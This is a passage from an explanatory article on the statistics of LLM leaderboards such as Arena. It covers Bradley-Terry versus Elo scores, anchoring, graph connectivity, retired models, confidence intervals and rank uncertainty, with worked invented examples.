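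Liu and colleagues tested the method on early Arena data. Ordinary Elo, averaged over 1,000 shuffles, predicted votes with a mean squared error of 0.1238, against 0.1234 for m-ELO and 0.1208 for am-ELO. They call am-ELO's advantage significant, but it is about the size of the margin they give for each figure, roughly 0.003. Their simulations, which corrupted the votes of up to half the voters, for example by reversing them, are more persuasive. Am-ELO cut the resulting inconsistency in the ranking to about 30% of what the other methods showed, except when votes were changed to ties, which hardly affected any of the rankings.

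The method needs many votes from each person, which Arena rarely gets. Liu and colleagues kept only voters with at least 50 votes, which left 42 people and 4,321 of the 33,000 votes. They also acknowledge that ability, as they define it, mainly measures agreement with other voters. A careful voter with unusual taste could therefore get the same low θ as someone clicking at random.

### Why people still say "Elo"

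At Gemini 3 Pro's launch in November 2025, Google's *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3* gave the model's Arena score as "1501 Elo". VentureBeat and The Decoder both reported an "Elo score" of 1501. But Arena had by then used Bradley-Terry for nearly two years. The ranking code it later published, described in LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, fits a Bradley-Terry model.

Arena's own usage probably explains much of this. The 2023 post that announced the switch has a column headed "Arena Elo Rating", and in a more recent reply to critics, Arena gives the size of an effect as "+11 Elo". The numbers also look like Elo scores because Arena rescales them to the range familiar from chess, a step it calls purely cosmetic. *Modelling Competitive Sports* (2017) suggested the joint name "Bradley-Terry-Élő models" to credit both sides.

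Bradley-Terry scores can reasonably be given in "Elo" points, since a gap of 100 points implies the same win probability under either method. But the name can mislead readers about how the scores change. A chess player's Elo score changes only when she plays, whereas a model's Bradley-Terry score can change without any new battles, because new votes on its past opponents change what its earlier results against them imply about its strength.

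## Which scores can be compared with each other?

Votes determine only the gaps between models' scores. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the predicted win probabilities, because they depend only on these gaps. Because of this property, called shift invariance, infinitely many sets of scores fit the same votes equally well, and whoever runs the ranking has to choose one.

### Choosing a zero point

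The usual solution is an anchor, which is a model's score or an average score that the ranking fixes at a chosen value. The four models in the invented table would have these scores, in Elo points, under three different anchors.

| Model | Dogwood fixed at 1,000 | Ash fixed at 1,114 | Average fixed at 1,500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 1,432 | 1,114 | 1,686 |
| Birch | 1,311 | 994 | 1,565 |
| Cedar | 1,241 | 923 | 1,495 |
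| Dogwood | 1,000 | 682 | 1,254 |

In every column, Ash is about 120 points ahead of Birch. An average is a less stable anchor than a single model, because it changes when models join or leave. If Dogwood left the table, the other three would have to average 1,500, and Ash would drop from 1,686 to 1,604 even if it lost no battles.

Arena anchors its scale to one model, Mistral's Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, which it sets to 1,114 points each time it calculates the leaderboard, according to LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*. A model that scores 1,500 is 386 points above Mixtral and has a 90% chance of beating it.

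The same conversion works for any two models on a board. A gap of 18 points gives the higher-scoring model a 52.6% chance of winning, or about five more wins than losses in 100 battles, and a gap of 100 points gives 64%. Ratios of scores are meaningless, so a model with 1,500 points isn't one and a half times as good as a model with 1,000. A different anchor could give the same two models 600 and 100.

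### The same number on two boards

A score on one leaderboard can't be compared directly with a score on another. *LivingArena* (Chen, Tu and colleagues, 2026) had ten models write test questions for one another, with three other models as judges. It converted the results into Elo scores, starting each model at 1,500. Elo updates leave the average unchanged, so a score of 1,500 was average for those ten models. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 1,430. On Arena's text leaderboard in November 2026, the "High" setting of Claude Opus 4.7 scored 1,501. The 71-point difference doesn't show that the model did better on Arena, because the two scales have unrelated zero points and the two contests test different skills.

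The problem also arises between Arena's own boards. In November 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 led the Expert leaderboard with 1,503 points, and Google announced a text score of 1,501 for Gemini 3 Pro. The Expert board uses only the 5.5% of prompts that Arena identifies as expert-level. Even if Mixtral had 1,114 points on both boards, the similar scores would mean only that Claude should beat Mixtral on expert prompts about as often as Gemini should beat it on prompts of all kinds. If Mixtral were especially weak on expert prompts, 1,500 would be easier to reach on the Expert board.

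Votes alone can't show how scores on one board relate to scores on another, because nobody votes on whether one model's poem is better than another model's program. *Polyrating* (2024) lists this limitation among the weaknesses of existing rating systems and offers a method for comparing ratings directly across tasks. Any such method must assume something about how the tasks are related.

Boards can also differ in who votes and how the scores are calculated. Arena let people vote on videos made from someone else's prompt until early 2026, when it moved video voting from Discord to its own site and allowed only the prompt's author to vote. In August 2025, Arena switched its Search leaderboard to ordinary Bradley-Terry, without the adjustment for writing style that it uses for chat, because style seemed to affect search votes differently.

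### When the votes leave a gap open

Two scores on the same board are comparable only if the battles connect the models well enough. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) cites a condition that the mathematician Lester Ford published in 1957. For every way of splitting the models into two groups, at least one model in each group must have beaten a model in the other. If ties count as half a win for each side, one tie between the groups is enough for that split. If the results meet this condition, the best-fitting scores are finite, and an anchor makes them unique.

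Four models can be split into two groups in only seven ways, but a board with 427 models has far too many splits to list. A computer can instead quickly check an equivalent condition, which is that a chain of wins (A beat B, B beat C and so on) leads from every model to every other.

The invented table meets the condition because Ash and Birch each beat the other at least once, as did Birch and Cedar, and Cedar and Dogwood. But the 100 battles between Birch and Cedar are the only link between the top two models and the bottom two, so changing their result shows how the condition can fail.

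| Birch's wins to Cedar's | Birch's best-fitting lead | Lead if one of Cedar's wins had gone to Birch |
|---|---|---|
| No battles | Undefined | – |
| 100 to 0 | Infinite | – |
| 99 to 1 | 798 points | Infinite |
| 6 to 4 | 70 points | 147 points |
| 60 to 40 | 70 points | 78 points |

With no battles between Birch and Cedar, the comparison graph is disconnected and splits into two pairs. Ash is still 120 points ahead of Birch, and Cedar 241 ahead of Dogwood, but we could add 500 points to both Ash and Birch without changing the probability of any observed vote. Software may print a ranking anyway. Many logistic regression programs slightly penalise large scores by default, which would centre each pair on zero. Cedar would then come first with 120 points and Ash second with 60, although the full table puts Ash 191 points ahead of Cedar.

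If Birch won all 100 battles, the graph would be connected but the results would be one-sided. A 400-point lead gives Birch a 0.007% chance of winning all 100, an 800-point lead gives 37%, and a 1,200-point lead gives 90%. A larger lead always makes that result more likely, so the best-fitting gap is infinite. This can happen even when no model has a perfect record, as here, where Ash and Birch have both lost battles, but only to each other.

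A single win for Cedar makes the gap finite, but the resulting gap of 798 points is unreliable because it depends on one vote. The gap is also defined but unreliable when Birch and Cedar have met only ten times, because one changed vote would more than double it, moving Cedar and Dogwood together relative to the other two. Gaps in a sparse but connected graph are noisy, and more votes on the existing links would make them more stable. A disconnected graph needs battles between pairs that have never met.

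### Seven models on two graphs

Singh and colleagues, many of whom worked at Cohere, a company with models on Arena, wrote mainly about developers' private testing. They also simulated how sparse graphs affect rankings. They gave seven models true scores between 1,000 and 1,450 and simulated 2,000 battles, without ties, on each of two graphs. In the dense graph, every model could meet every other, though not equally often, while in the sparse graph, each met only some of the others. They then calculated Bradley-Terry scores with Arena's published code.

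The ranking from the dense graph matched the true order of all seven models. The ranking from the sparse graph had the bottom four in the wrong places. Three of those four had true scores of 1,200, 1,150 and 1,101, so fairly small errors could swap them.

Singh and colleagues describe the second graph as "sparse" and "disconnected", so it's hard to tell whether the errors came from noise or from a score gap that the votes left undefined. They also show only one set of battles for each graph, so we can't estimate from the simulation how often a sparse graph would produce the wrong order.

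It also doesn't show that Arena's graph has this problem. The researchers had no access to Arena's raw data and didn't model their graphs on it. Ameli and colleagues analysed Arena votes up to September 2024, which suggest that its graph was well connected. The votes cover 3,455 of the 8,256 possible pairs among 129 models, so the average model had been compared with about 54 others. A few models could still have been poorly connected, but a complete break in the graph seems unlikely. A retired model also keeps its links as long as its votes stay in the calculation.

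Score comparisons are more likely to be unreliable on small leaderboards. In November 2025, the Expert leaderboard had 209,178 votes on 213 models, an average of about nine per possible pair.

### One opponent for everyone

The automatic benchmarks Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval each compare every model with a single reference model, and a language model judges the answers. This uses the fewest links that can connect all the models. The score gap between any two other models is the difference between their gaps to the reference.

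In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) tested how much the choice of reference matters. Their reference, which they call an "anchor", is the opponent that models are compared with, so choosing a different one changes the evidence the scores are based on. On Arena, Mixtral only sets the zero point, and choosing a different zero point moves all the scores together.

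In one experiment, five language models judged every possible pair of 22 models on 750 prompts from Arena-Hard, for a total of 866,250 comparisons. Each judge's full ranking was then compared with the rankings produced when models were compared only with a single reference model. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the best reference was Gemma 3 27B, a mid-ranked model, which put about 5 of the 231 pairs of models in the wrong order. The worst was o3, the strongest model in the set, with about 21 pairs in the wrong order. Llama 4 Maverick, near the bottom of the ranking, was almost as bad, with about 20.

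A very strong reference model wins too often to separate its opponents. On about 500 of the 750 prompts, o3 beat every other model, and those results don't show how the others compare. If it had won on every prompt, the votes could not have ranked the other 21 models. Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend a mid-ranked reference for leaderboards that need one.

The single-reference rankings put between 66% and 79% of model pairs in the same order as Arena's ranking, which comes from human votes. The share was lowest with o3 as the reference and highest with Qwen3 32B. Even 79% is well below the agreement with DeepSeek-V3's own full ranking, perhaps because Arena's voters had different tastes or asked different questions. The experiment used only machine judges, so it doesn't show how much the choice of reference would matter with human judges.

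### Scores from different years

A Bradley-Terry fit to all of Arena's votes assumes that one model's probability of beating another was the same in 2023 as it would be now, but the prompts have changed a lot since then.

According to Singh and colleagues, the share of prompts in languages other than English grew from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. The Russian share rose from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. The Chinese share rose from between 5% and 7% in 2023 to 16.4% in March 2024, when Arena introduced a Chinese leaderboard, then fell to 6.2% in January 2025.

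The public data behind these figures ends in August 2024, and its later months seem to come only from battles involving Cohere's models. This shouldn't distort the mix of languages much if LMArena chooses models without regard to the language of the prompt. LMArena's own data from mid-2025 also supports the overall trend, with only slightly more than half of prompts in English.

LMArena also reports more coding and hard prompts since April 2025, and fewer prompts on mathematics, creative writing and following instructions. Part of this change came from replacing the language model that sorts prompts into categories. The new model was stricter about what counted as following instructions.

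The way people vote has changed too. Since May 2025, users have been able to continue a conversation after voting, with two newly drawn models that both see the winning answer. About 30% of votes in the new interface came from these later rounds. Including them lowered the scores of all the Gemini models and raised those of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick, although the models had not changed. Gemini models did better in later rounds when the earlier answer had also come from a Gemini model, so a model's score depended partly on which models had answered before it.

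Arena sometimes changes which votes count. In July 2026, it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards using only votes from 1 July onwards. The model's scores from before and after that change are based on different votes, even though its name is the same.

### Retired models

These changes are a particular problem for models that no longer take part in battles. According to LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* from September 2025, Arena may retire a model because it is no longer available, its developer has released a newer version, or several companies offer something better and cheaper. After that, the model's record covers only the prompts, voters and opponents from when it was active.

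Singh and colleagues found that 205 of Arena's 243 public models had averaged ten or fewer battles between 3 March and 23 April 2025. They call these models "silently deprecated", since Arena's code listed only 47 as retired. They counted inactive models, which could include some that Arena hadn't deliberately retired. By their count, 80% of proprietary models and nearly 90% of models that anyone can download had been retired, either officially or silently. In its reply, Arena promised to mark retired models explicitly, and the September policy refers to a public list of them.

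Singh and colleagues tested how retiring a model could affect the rankings by simulating four models with different strengths on two types of task. The first 1,000 battles were mostly on Task 1, and the next 1,000 shifted towards Task 2. They compared a version where all four models stayed throughout with one where model D left after the first 1,000 battles. The table shows each model's average result against the other three, calculated from the paper's win probabilities with a tie counted as half a win.

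| Model | Task 1 | Task 2 | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 48% | 67% | 58% |
| B | 72% | 40% | 56% |
| C | 53% | 30% | 42% |
| D | 27% | 63% | 45% |

If the two tasks count equally and all pairs meet equally often, the order is A, B, D, C. If the first half consists only of Task 1 and D leaves after it, the same probabilities give B, A, C, D. This fits Singh and colleagues' report that retiring D lowered A and D in the ranking and raised B and C.

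D falls because it leaves before the tasks that suit it arrive. A and B also change order, although both stay to the end, because B avoids the 80% of Task 2 battles it would have lost to D, and A misses the 80% it would have won against D.

The researchers treat the ranking without retirement as the true one, but it is only an average over old and new tasks. A person choosing a model for Task 2 would want the order A, D, B, C, which keeping D on the site doesn't produce either. The simulated change is also extreme, since D goes from last on Task 1 to second on Task 2. The simulation shows that retiring one model can reorder the others, but not how often this happens on Arena. That would depend on how much real models' win probabilities differ between old and new prompts.

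Arena states in its policy that reweighting the battles keeps its scores unbiased however it chooses the pairs. It weights each battle in inverse proportion to how often similar battles appear. This can correct for showing some pairs more than others, but only if each pair's win probability stays constant. In the simulation, all of D's battles come from the first period, so giving them more weight wouldn't show how D performs on Task 2.

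### Linking one period to the next

A retired model can be compared with a new one through models that were active in both periods. Suppose model B led the retired model A by 50 points in the 2024 votes, and the new model C leads B by 100 points in the 2026 votes. Adding the gaps puts C 150 points ahead of A, a win probability of 70%. But if B would lead A by 100 points on the 2026 prompts, C's true lead over A is 200 points and the probability is 76%. Without new battles for A, there is no way to tell from the votes which lead is right.

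Having several linking models allows a partial check of whether a single constant can align the old and new scores. If two of these models were 30 points apart in 2024 and are still about 30 apart in 2026, it probably can. If the gap has grown to 80 points, and chance can't explain the change, no single constant will align the two periods.

Fixing Mixtral at 1,114 in every period, as LMArena does in its charts of scores over time, gives the periods a common reference point, but scores can still change when the models don't. If voters started asking for more code, and Mixtral were unusually bad at it, every other model would seem to improve. A lasting change in the gap between two unchanged models is evidence that the prompts, the voters or the interface have changed.

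The most direct remedy is to put the old model back into the voting, as Chiang and colleagues did with the March 2023 version of GPT-4. Without new votes, it's safer to take both scores from the same leaderboard on the same day than to compare a current score with an archived one. For example, the difference between Vicuna-13B's 1,169 points in May 2023 and Granite 4.1 8B's 1,305 in November 2026 wouldn't give a meaningful estimate of how often Granite would beat Vicuna.

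## How precise is a score?

Each score is an estimate because it is based on a limited number of votes. Arena shows the confidence interval for each score with a ± and uses these intervals to calculate each model's rank spread. If the sampling were repeated many times, 95% of the 95% intervals calculated would contain the true value.

### A rule of thumb

Suppose a model has n battles against equally strong opponents whose scores we know exactly. Each battle is then like a coin toss, and the model's share of wins has a standard error (the typical size of its random error) of 0.5/√n. For 100 battles, that is 5 percentage points. Near 50%, a change of one percentage point in the win probability changes the log-odds by about 0.04, so the standard error of the score is 2/√n log-odds. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the estimate, and one unit of log-odds is 173.7 Elo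 points:

half-width of the interval ≈ 1.96 × 173.7 × 2/√n ≈ 681/√n Elo points

The interval is ±68 points after 100 battles, ±22 after 1,000 and ±7 after 10,000. Halving it takes four times as many battles, and getting it down to ±1 would take about 464,000. Battles against much weaker or stronger opponents provide less information because their results are predictable. Against an opponent 400 points away, a model needs about three times as many battles for the same precision as against an equal one.

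*AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary of Arena's leaderboards by the Chinese news site IT之家, gives the intervals and vote counts for 23–29 November 2026. The last column applies the rule, assuming these are 95% intervals.

| Model | Leaderboard | Votes | Published interval | 681/√n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (xHigh) | Front-end coding | 2,159 | ±15 | 14.7 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Text | 4,255 | ±10 | 10.4 |
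| Gemini 4 Neon | Text | 5,611 | ±8 | 9.1 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Text | 28,856 | ±5 | 4.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Text | 64,030 | ±4 | 2.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Text | 84,109 | ±3 | 2.3 |

The rule works well for models with a few thousand votes. It also predicts how an interval shrinks as votes accumulate. Gemini 4 Argon's interval was ±9 in early October, when IT之家 listed it with 4,892 votes, and ±5 in mid-November, when IT之家 listed 20,779.

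For models with many votes, the published intervals are wider than the rule would give. The rule leaves out errors in the opponents' scores, which don't shrink when one model collects more votes. Arena also gives extra weight to pairs it has rarely shown, which widens the intervals. On October's video leaderboard, HappyHorse 1.0 had 22,264 votes and an interval of ±13. The rule gives ±4.6 for that many votes, and would give ±13 for about 2,700 evenly matched battles. Heavy weights on a few rare pairs could explain the gap, because a small share of the votes would then largely determine the score.

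### Precise relative to what?

Votes determine only the gaps between scores, so an interval always describes the distance from some reference point, or anchor. To show how much the choice of anchor matters, here are the four invented models' scores with 95% intervals under two of them.

| Model | Dogwood fixed at 1,000 | Ash fixed at 1,114 |
|---|---|---|
| Ash | 1,432 ± 95 | 1,114 |
| Birch | 1,311 ± 85 | 994 ± 42 |
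| Cedar | 1,241 ± 49 | 923 ± 81 |
| Dogwood | 1,000 | 682 ± 95 |

The anchor has no interval because its score is fixed by choice. With the same votes, Birch's interval is ±42 when Ash is the anchor and ±85 when Dogwood is. Ash had 300 battles, so the rule would give it ±39, which is close to the uncertainty of its gap to Birch, the only model it met. The gap between Ash and Dogwood is the sum of three gaps (Ash to Birch, Birch to Cedar, and Cedar to Dogwood), so the variances (squared standard errors) of all three add up. More than half of the total variance comes from the 100 battles between Birch and Cedar, in which Ash took no part.

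### Three ways to compute an interval

The standard likelihood formula uses the curvature of the log-likelihood at its peak. If a small change in a score would make the observed votes much less probable, the peak is sharp and the interval is narrow. For a single pair with n battles and a win probability of p, the variance of the score gap is 1/(n × p × (1 − p)). With many models, a computer puts the n × p × (1 − p) terms for all the pairs into a matrix and inverts it. The intervals for the four invented models come from this formula.

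The bootstrap replaces the formula with repeated simulation. A program draws battles at random from the real ones until it has as many as in the original set, so some battles appear more than once and others not at all. It fits the scores to this new sample, repeats the process many times and measures how much the scores vary. This shows how much the scores depend on which votes happened to come in, whereas the shuffling Arena did when it used Elo changed only the order of the votes. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), an analysis of the French arena compar:IA, uses 1,000 such samples.

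The bootstrap is slow on millions of votes, and it can fail when the gap between two models depends on very few results. If Birch had beaten Cedar 99 times and lost once, 37% of the samples would leave out Cedar's only win, and Birch's best-fitting lead in those samples would be infinite.

The "sandwich" formula compares how much the results actually vary with how much the Bradley-Terry model expects them to vary. For one pair:

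variance = B / I²

Here I is the sum of p × (1 − p) over all the battles, which is the variation that the Bradley-Terry model predicts. B is the sum of the squared differences between each result and p. If the Bradley-Terry model is right, B and I are about equal, and the formula reduces to the standard one. With more than two AI models, B and I become matrices, and B sits between two copies of the inverse of I, which gives the method its name.

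The two formulas can give different intervals when some battles are ties. Suppose two models have 1,000 battles, with 400 wins each and 200 ties that count as half a win for each model. The standard formula treats every battle as a win or a loss, so I is 250 and the interval is ±22 points. A tie matches the expected result of 0.5 and adds nothing to B, so B is 200 and the sandwich interval is ±19 points. This may be why Gemini 4 Neon's published interval is slightly narrower than the rule gives, since about a fifth of the Arena votes up to September 2024 were ties.

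### What the interval surrounds

Chiang and colleagues chose the sandwich formula partly because it stays valid in large samples even when the Bradley-Terry formula is wrong, a result they credit to Huber (1967) and White (1982). In that case, the interval is for the scores that best fit the whole population of votes, and those scores depend on how often each pair of models is compared.

Suppose the true probabilities are 60% for A against B, 60% for B against C and 75% for A against C, which no three scores can reproduce. Even with unlimited votes, A's best-fitting lead over B would depend on the mix of pairs:

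| Mix of pairs | A's lead over B |
|---|---|
| A and C never meet | 70 points |
| All pairs meet equally often | 86 points |
| A and C meet ten times as often as the other pairs | 94 points |

None of these differences comes from chance, so a confidence interval doesn't cover them. Chiang and colleagues define the true scores as those that fit an equal mix of all pairs, and they weight the votes accordingly. In the example, their interval for A's lead over B would narrow towards 86 points as votes came in, and would eventually exclude 70 points, the lead that matches A's real 60% win rate against B. The interval shows how precisely the votes estimate a summary of all the pairs, so a reader who wants to know how often A beats B should look at their direct battles, if there are enough of them.

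### Do the intervals contain the true scores?

Chiang and colleagues used simulated votes to test how often the intervals contain the true score, because the true scores behind real votes are unknown. They drew true scores at random, generated votes from them and computed the intervals, with 20 trials for each setting. The intervals contained the true score about as often as intended, regardless of the number of models. They were wider when there were more models, presumably because the same number of votes was spread over more of them.

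This is good evidence that the calculation works when its assumptions hold. The simulation generated its votes from the scores, so it doesn't test what happens when the Bradley-Terry formula is wrong or when votes depend on one another.

In the same simulation set-up, sandwich and bootstrap intervals had nearly identical widths. Chiang and colleagues also compared them on 213,576 real votes. The sandwich intervals were wider but more stable than the bootstrap ones in small samples. They were narrower in large samples, which is why the researchers chose the sandwich method for Arena.

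According to Arena's changelog, however, the leaderboard used the bootstrap until July 2025, then switched to a closed-form calculation that needs no resampling. The new method relies on the central limit theorem for M-estimators, a family that includes maximum-likelihood estimators. The sandwich is the usual variance formula for this family. Arena found that the new intervals closely matched the bootstrap ones. The published intervals became wider because the same update also introduced a new weighting of battles.

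The closed-form calculation is part of Arena-Rank, the package that produces the leaderboards. LMArena reports that Arena-Rank runs more than 30 times faster than the old code, partly because it no longer needs the bootstrap. The package's example code computes 95% intervals.

### When votes are not independent

In their basic forms, all three methods treat votes as independent, but votes from the same person are not fully independent because people have consistent tastes.

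Suppose 100 people each vote ten times on A against B. Half of the public likes A's style and picks A 80% of the time, while the other half picks A only 20% of the time, so the models are evenly matched overall. If the 1,000 votes were independent, the interval would be ±22 points. But the result also depends on who happens to vote. If 55 of the 100 people like A's style, A would win 530 votes on average, which would put it 21 points ahead. More votes from the same people wouldn't correct this. Accounting for it widens the interval to ±44 points, the same precision as about 236 independent votes.

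A cluster-robust sandwich formula can calculate this wider interval. The ordinary version squares each vote's difference from its expected result, which adds 0.25 per vote, or 2.5 for one person's ten votes. The cluster-robust version adds up a person's differences before squaring them. Someone who picks A eight times when the expected number is five has a total difference of 3, which adds 9. The average per person in this example is 10.6, more than four times 2.5, so the standard error roughly doubles. A bootstrap can also account for repeat voters by resampling people, with all their votes, instead of single battles. The bootstrap in *What Wins a Vote?* resamples battles, so its intervals are probably somewhat too narrow if some people voted many times.

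Clusters can also come from the items being judged. In *RankJudge*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026) ranked 21 language models by how well they judged pairs of conversations in which one conversation had a planted flaw. All the judges saw the same pairs, and an ambiguous pair could fool many of them, so the researchers grouped the results by conversation pair when they calculated the intervals.

Repeat voters probably affect Arena's scores less than those in the invented example. Early users cast 2.7 votes on average, usually on different pairs of models. If the 1,000 votes in the example came from people who cast three each instead of ten, the correct interval would be about 31% wider than for independent votes (±28 points instead of ±22).

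An average can hide a few very active users, though. Chiang and colleagues identified 25 people who sent repetitive or meaningless prompts, such as "hi" 100 times, and tested a method for detecting them from their votes. At one setting, it caught 13 of the 25 and wrongly flagged one of 25 normal users. Arena added a filter for unusual voting patterns in September 2025.

Duplicate prompts cause a similar problem. If hundreds of people send the same riddle and the models give much the same answers each time, their votes are hundreds of opinions about one task. Since July 2025, Arena has counted how often each prompt appears and kept only a limited number of votes on the most common ones, which removes about 10% of all votes. The method matches identical prompts, so it presumably misses reworded versions of the same riddle.

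### Errors that more votes don't remove

A score's interval applies to the voters and prompts behind the votes, and both can change. If Arena tested a model anonymously before release, it marks the model's score as "preliminary" until enough votes have come in after the launch. When Arena began counting battles from direct chats in May 2026, it expected the additional votes to narrow the intervals. But these battles have a different mix of prompts, so the scores could also shift.

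Systematic bias is harder to notice because the interval doesn't reflect it. Suppose something unrelated to quality adds 15 points to a model's score. After 1,000 votes, an interval of ±22 will usually still contain the true score, but after 100,000 votes the interval is ±2 and will almost certainly exclude it.

Tang and colleagues found a large bias of this kind in their own ranking of judges. GPT-5.5 ranked second as a judge on test conversations it had written. When Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a new set, GPT-5.5 fell to seventh and Opus 4.7 rose from eleventh to third. The new set had only 107 usable pairs, but the other 19 judges stayed in nearly the same order, so chance is unlikely to explain why these two models moved so far.

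## How certain is a model's rank?

A model's rank is less certain than its score because the rank also depends on every other model's score. On 18 November 2026, 15 models on Arena's text leaderboard had scores between 1,473 and 1,476 points, filling places 33 to 47. The model in 33rd place had a score of 1,476 ± 4 points, based on nearly 70,000 votes. A score of 1,472 would change its win probabilities by only about half a percentage point but would put it behind the other 14 models.

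### Arena's two rules

Arena used to allow for this uncertainty in the rank itself:

rank of M = 1 + number of models whose lower endpoint is above M's upper endpoint

The ranking compared the endpoints of the scores' confidence intervals, so a model lost a place only to models whose intervals lay entirely above its own. Chiang and colleagues point out that if every interval contains its model's true score, no model gets a rank worse than its true one.

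The old rule favored models with few votes. On the November leaderboard, a Moonshot model and an OpenAI model both scored 1,485 points. The Moonshot model had a margin of error of ±10 points from 3,995 votes, and the OpenAI model had one of ±4 from 43,925. The old rule would have ranked the Moonshot model ninth and the OpenAI model 13th.

LMArena gave this problem as its reason for changing the rule. The leaderboard now shows a raw rank, which is the model's position by score alone, and a rank spread, which runs from the best to the worst rank that the intervals allow:

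best rank of M = 1 + number of other models whose lower endpoint is above M's upper endpoint

worst rank of M = 1 + number of other models whose upper endpoint is above M's lower endpoint

The best rank in each model's range is the same as its old rank. The Moonshot model, which has fewer votes, has a range of 9–50, while the OpenAI model has a range of 13–34, so having fewer votes now widens the range in both directions.

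### The top ten in October 2026

IT之家 published the scores and intervals for 5–11 October, but not the rank spreads. The last column shows the results of applying the two formulas to the ten leading models.

| Raw rank | Model | Score | Interval | Rank spread among the ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 4 Argon (High) | 1,525 ± 9 | 1,516–1,534 | 1 |
| 2 | Claude Opus 5.5 (High) | 1,507 ± 8 | 1,499–1,515 | 2–9 |
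| 3 | Claude Opus 4.6 (High) | 1,504 ± 3 | 1,501–1,507 | 2–7 |
| 4 | Claude Fable 5 (High) | 1,504 ± 4 | 1,500–1,508 | 2–8 |
| 5 | Claude Opus 4.7 (High) | 1,501 ± 4 | 1,497–1,505 | 2–10 |
| 6 | Claude Fable 5.1 (Max) | 1,501 ± 6 | 1,495–1,507 | 2–10 |
| 7 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 1,498 ± 3 | 1,495–1,501 | 2–10 |
| 8 | Gemini 3.8 Flash (High) | 1,497 ± 5 | 1,492–1,502 | 2–10 |
| 9 | Muse Spark 1.3 (Max) | 1,494 ± 6 | 1,488–1,500 | 3–10 |
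| 10 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 1,494 ± 4 | 1,490–1,498 | 5–10 |

Claude Opus 5.5's interval runs from 1,499 to 1,515. Only Argon's interval lies wholly above that range, so the best rank Opus 5.5 could have is second. Eight of the other nine models have upper endpoints above 1,499, so its worst rank is ninth. Seven models could be second, and their scores are all within ten points of one another. The worst ranks could be lower on the full leaderboard, because models below tenth place may have intervals that overlap with those in this group. Rounding also matters, because only one point separates Argon's interval from that of Opus 5.5.

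LMArena counts two models as tied if their rank spreads overlap, which seems too broad. A rank spread describes one model's possible positions against the whole field, so two spreads can overlap even when the order of the two models is clear. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 (High) has a spread of 2–7 and Claude Opus 4.7 has one of 5–10, so they would count as tied, even though the first model's score interval lies entirely above the second's.

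### Overlapping intervals don't show a tie

Overlapping score intervals are also weak evidence of a tie. In the October table, Claude Opus 5.5's interval is 1,499–1,515 and Muse Spark 1.3's is 1,488–1,500. Muse Spark would be the better model only if its score were too low and Opus 5.5's too high by a combined 13 points, and two large errors in opposite directions are less likely than one.

The right test is whether the interval for the gap between the two scores excludes zero. If the errors are independent, the interval's half-width is √(8² + 6²) = 10 points, so the gap is 13 ± 10, which excludes zero. By this test alone, Opus 5.5 is ahead, although the order is undecided under the overlap rule.

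The errors are often not independent, because the two scores depend on some of the same battles. Chetverikov, Mogstad and colleagues (2024), in *csranks*, give the full formula:

variance of the gap = variance of A's score + variance of B's score − 2 × covariance

The covariance measures how much the two errors vary together. Arena's leaderboard doesn't show it, so readers can only assume it is zero.

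The assumption that the scores' errors are independent can be badly wrong. In the invented example, with Dogwood as the anchor, Ash scored 1,432 ± 95 and Birch scored 1,311 ± 85. Treating the errors as independent gives a gap of 120 ± 127, which suggests we can't tell the models apart. But most of the uncertainty is in how far both models are above Dogwood, and that part cancels when we subtract one score from the other. The correct interval is 120 ± 42, the same width as Birch's interval when Ash is the anchor.

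The example also shows that rank spreads can depend on the anchor, even when the votes are the same. With Dogwood fixed, the intervals for Ash and Birch overlap, and Ash's rank spread is 1–2. With Ash fixed, Birch's interval lies entirely below Ash's score, and Ash's rank spread is just 1. The interval for the gap between two models' scores doesn't depend on the anchor, because the anchor cancels when one score is subtracted from the other.

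### Hundreds of intervals at once

On a leaderboard of 427 models, about 21 of the 95% intervals should miss their model's true score, even if the method works perfectly. If ten intervals were independent, all ten would contain their true scores only 60% of the time. A rank depends on all the scores, so it is subject to all these chances of error. Statisticians call this the problem of multiplicity.

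The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted 5% error among the intervals. With 50 models, each interval gets an error rate of 0.1% and becomes about 1.7 times as wide. With 427 models, the intervals become about twice as wide.

Chiang and colleagues say that a ranking technically requires a correction of this kind. They used a chi-square confidence region, which contains all the scores at once with 95% probability. Individual intervals taken from such a region are very cautious because, for 50 models, each would be about four times as wide as an interval computed for that model alone. The paper describes the correction as conservative and reports results with and without it.

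Arena's published intervals are about as wide as individual 95% intervals should be, so its rank spreads evidently include no correction for multiple comparisons. The overlap rule is strict, which partly makes up for this. If two models have independent intervals of equal width, the intervals do not overlap only when the gap between the models' scores is more than 2.77 times its standard error. For two equally strong models, that happens by chance 0.6% of the time, compared with 5% in the usual test.

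This isn't enough where many models are close together. The model in 33rd place in November had a rank spread of 24–51, which covers 28 places. If 28 models were equally strong and had equally precise, independent scores, the overlap rule would wrongly separate any given model from at least one of the others about 9% of the time. It would wrongly separate at least one pair in the group about half the time. A rank spread built from 95% intervals can therefore be too wide when there are only two models and too narrow when many are close together, so it isn't a 95% interval for the rank.

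### Confidence sets for ranks

A confidence set for a rank is a range of ranks computed to contain the true one a stated share of the time. Mogstad, Romano and colleagues (2020), in *Inference for Ranks with Applications to Mobility across Neighborhoods and Academic Achievement*, build such sets from the gaps between scores. For one model, the method has three steps:

1. Estimate the model's gap to every other model, and the standard error of each gap.
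2. Widen the intervals for these gaps until they contain all the true gaps at once with 95% probability.
3. Count the models that are clearly better and the models that are clearly worse, meaning those whose gap intervals exclude zero.

If, out of p models, b are clearly better than a given model and w are clearly worse, the set of its possible ranks runs from b + 1 to p − w. Whenever all the intervals contain the true gaps, every ordering they establish is correct, so the true rank must be in the set.

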